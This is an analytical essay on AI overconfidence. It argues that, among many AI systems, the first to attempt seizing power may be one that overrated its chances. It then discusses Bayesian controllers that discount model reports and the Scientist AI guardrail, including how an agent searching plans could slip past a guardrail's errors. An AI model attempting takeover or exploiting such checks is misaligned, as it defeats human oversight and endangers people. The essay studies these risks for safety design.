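Even if most capable systems judged their own abilities accurately, the first one to attempt something drastic might be one that overestimated itself. Suppose many AI systems are close to being able to take control of the world from people, and they differ in how accurately they judge their chances. One may wrongly believe that it can succeed, and try, before any of them is able to.

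The argument is most plausible for plans that nobody can rehearse. An AI system could learn to influence public opinion from millions of small trials, but it can't get that kind of practice at fighting a war. Rivalry makes the problem worse, because if a system expects others with different goals to act soon, it has a reason to act before it has checked its own estimates.

The more systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one will overrate itself enough to try. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 10% with five systems, 64% with 50 and more than 99.9% with 500. But systems don't make independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model will tend to misjudge the same plan in the same way, so the chance that at least one tries may be little higher than for a single copy. Even models from different companies share errors. When Kaddour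 and colleagues asked three models to predict success before the work began, all three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Selection can produce overconfidence among the systems that act, even if systems have no bias on average. Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of success whichever system tries it. A third of the systems estimate 10%, a third 30% and a third 50%, so their average is right. If a system acts only when it estimates at least a 40% chance, those that act will all expect a 50% chance but succeed 30% of the time. A system that knew how noisy such estimates were would lower its 50% towards 30% and not act. If no other system had acted, it could also treat that as evidence that its estimate was too high.

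One reply is that a system with exceptional abilities is unlikely to be so wrong about something so important to it. Another is that badly calibrated systems tend to lose out earlier. For instance, a system that overrates its stock market forecasts will lose money, and its developers will replace it. Both replies have some force, but a trading system could succeed for years by judging share prices well, without ever having to estimate how people would respond to an attempt to seize power.

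Systems might also hold back in the hope that a more capable system will later look after their interests in return. That would probably take more sophistication than ordinary good calibration, so it gives little reassurance about the earliest systems. A failed attempt might warn people in time to prevent a worse one, or it might do terrible damage.

Perhaps the most likely drastic mistake is building a successor that doesn't keep the intended goals, rather than seizing power. A system improving its own successors would have to judge whether each new version would keep those goals, and this may be harder to check than almost any other forecast it makes. The selection argument applies here too, because if several systems are careful and one is careless, the careless one will finish its successor first.

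### A controller that discounts what models say

If a model doesn't correct its own overconfidence, the software around it might. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that the systems coordinating language models should make decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but that the models themselves don't need to be Bayesian. In their proposal, a separate controller estimates the probability of something that matters to the task, such as whether a piece of code works. It updates that estimate by treating the models' output as evidence, and decides whether to consult another model, run a test, stop or ask a person.

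If $r_{t-1}(y)$ is the controller's probability for outcome $y$, and a model then produces message $z_t$, the new probability is

$$r_t(y) \propto r_{t-1}(y)\, p(z_t \mid y)^{\alpha}.$$

This is Bayes' theorem with an exponent $\alpha$ that reduces the weight of unreliable sources. The controller learns $p(z_t \mid y)$, the probability of message $z_t$ given outcome $y$, from records of past tasks.

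Suppose 35% of a coding agent's patches work, and a reviewing model approves 90% of the working patches and 75% of the broken ones. An approval multiplies the odds that a patch works by 0.9 / 0.75, or 1.2, which raises the probability from 35% to 39%. Even if the reviewing model reports 95% confidence, the controller makes only this small adjustment, as long as it has learned how unreliable such reports have been.

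The controller can then compare its options. If releasing a working patch gains 1 point, releasing a broken one loses 1, and holding a patch back scores 0, releasing the patch loses 0.21 points on average. A complete test that deducts 0.3 points is worth running, because the controller can then release the patch only if it works, for an average gain of 0.09 points after the deduction.

The controller can still be overconfident if it misjudges how independent its evidence is. Suppose it asks for ten reviews from copies of the same model, and all ten approve. If it treats the reviews as independent, the probability rises to 77%, and it prefers to release the patch without testing. But if the copies always agree, the last nine reviews add nothing, and the right probability is still 39%. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 for each review would give the right answer in that case, but in practice somebody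 has to find out how closely the reviewers' errors match.

Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that the controller's model of how messages relate to outcomes may be wrong. They recommend checking the controller's probabilities against results, giving evidence less weight when conditions change, and handing uncertain cases to people. Their examples are starting points for designers rather than finished systems with test results.

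Some developers doubt that such a controller is necessary. Carefully written prompts already coordinate agents well on many short tasks where mistakes are easy to fix, and Papamarkou and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that these methods fail for lack of explicit probabilities. Other approaches, such as planning for the worst case or learning by trial and error, don't require a probability for every hypothesis. The case for the controller is stronger when tasks are long and checks take substantial resources, because it then has to choose which checks are worth running.

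More fundamentally, the controller needs the same records that would let an agent correct itself. It can learn that enthusiastic code reviews mean little because thousands of old patches have known results, but no similar records exist for a first attempt at a new technology. The controller also considers only the possibilities that someone has listed. In one of the paper's examples, agents investigate a service outage that might come from a memory leak, a timing bug or a change in another company's software. If the cause is actually a failed disk, a controller with only those three hypotheses could become almost certain of one of them even if it updated perfectly.

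### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design called Scientist AI, which would be built to estimate Bayesian probabilities and not to pursue goals in the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data. Another would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. The system could help human scientists, or act as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high.

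Giving weight to several theories guards against one kind of overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but a planned experiment is harmless under the first and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster under the second. A system that accepts only the first theory estimates no risk, while one that weights both equally estimates a 10% risk. A cautious guardrail might use the 20% figure, since the data don't rule out the second theory.

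Exact Bayesian averaging over every theory is impossible in practice, so a Scientist AI would have to approximate it with a trained network. More computing power could improve the approximation, but the network might still give poor probabilities on questions unlike those in its training, such as questions about new technologies. Averaging also wouldn't help if every theory the network considered were wrong in the same direction. The design removes one source of overconfidence, the incentive to please people or win rewards, but it can't provide data on outcomes that haven't been observed.

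An agent that searches for plans could also exploit the guardrail's errors without meaning to. Suppose 1,000 possible plans each carry a 10% risk, and the guardrail mistakenly rates five of them below 1%, its limit for accepting a plan. If the agent keeps proposing plans until the guardrail accepts one, it will end up with one of those five. Selecting for low estimates of danger picks out those that are too low, as it does with the first system to attempt something drastic.

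Outside correction also depends on what people do with the system's answer. A well-calibrated system might conclude that its developer can't safely continue with a project. If the developer is racing a competitor, it could stop, or it could retrain the system until the estimate was more welcome. This retraining would make the system overconfident again, even if its designers had built it to report its uncertainty well.
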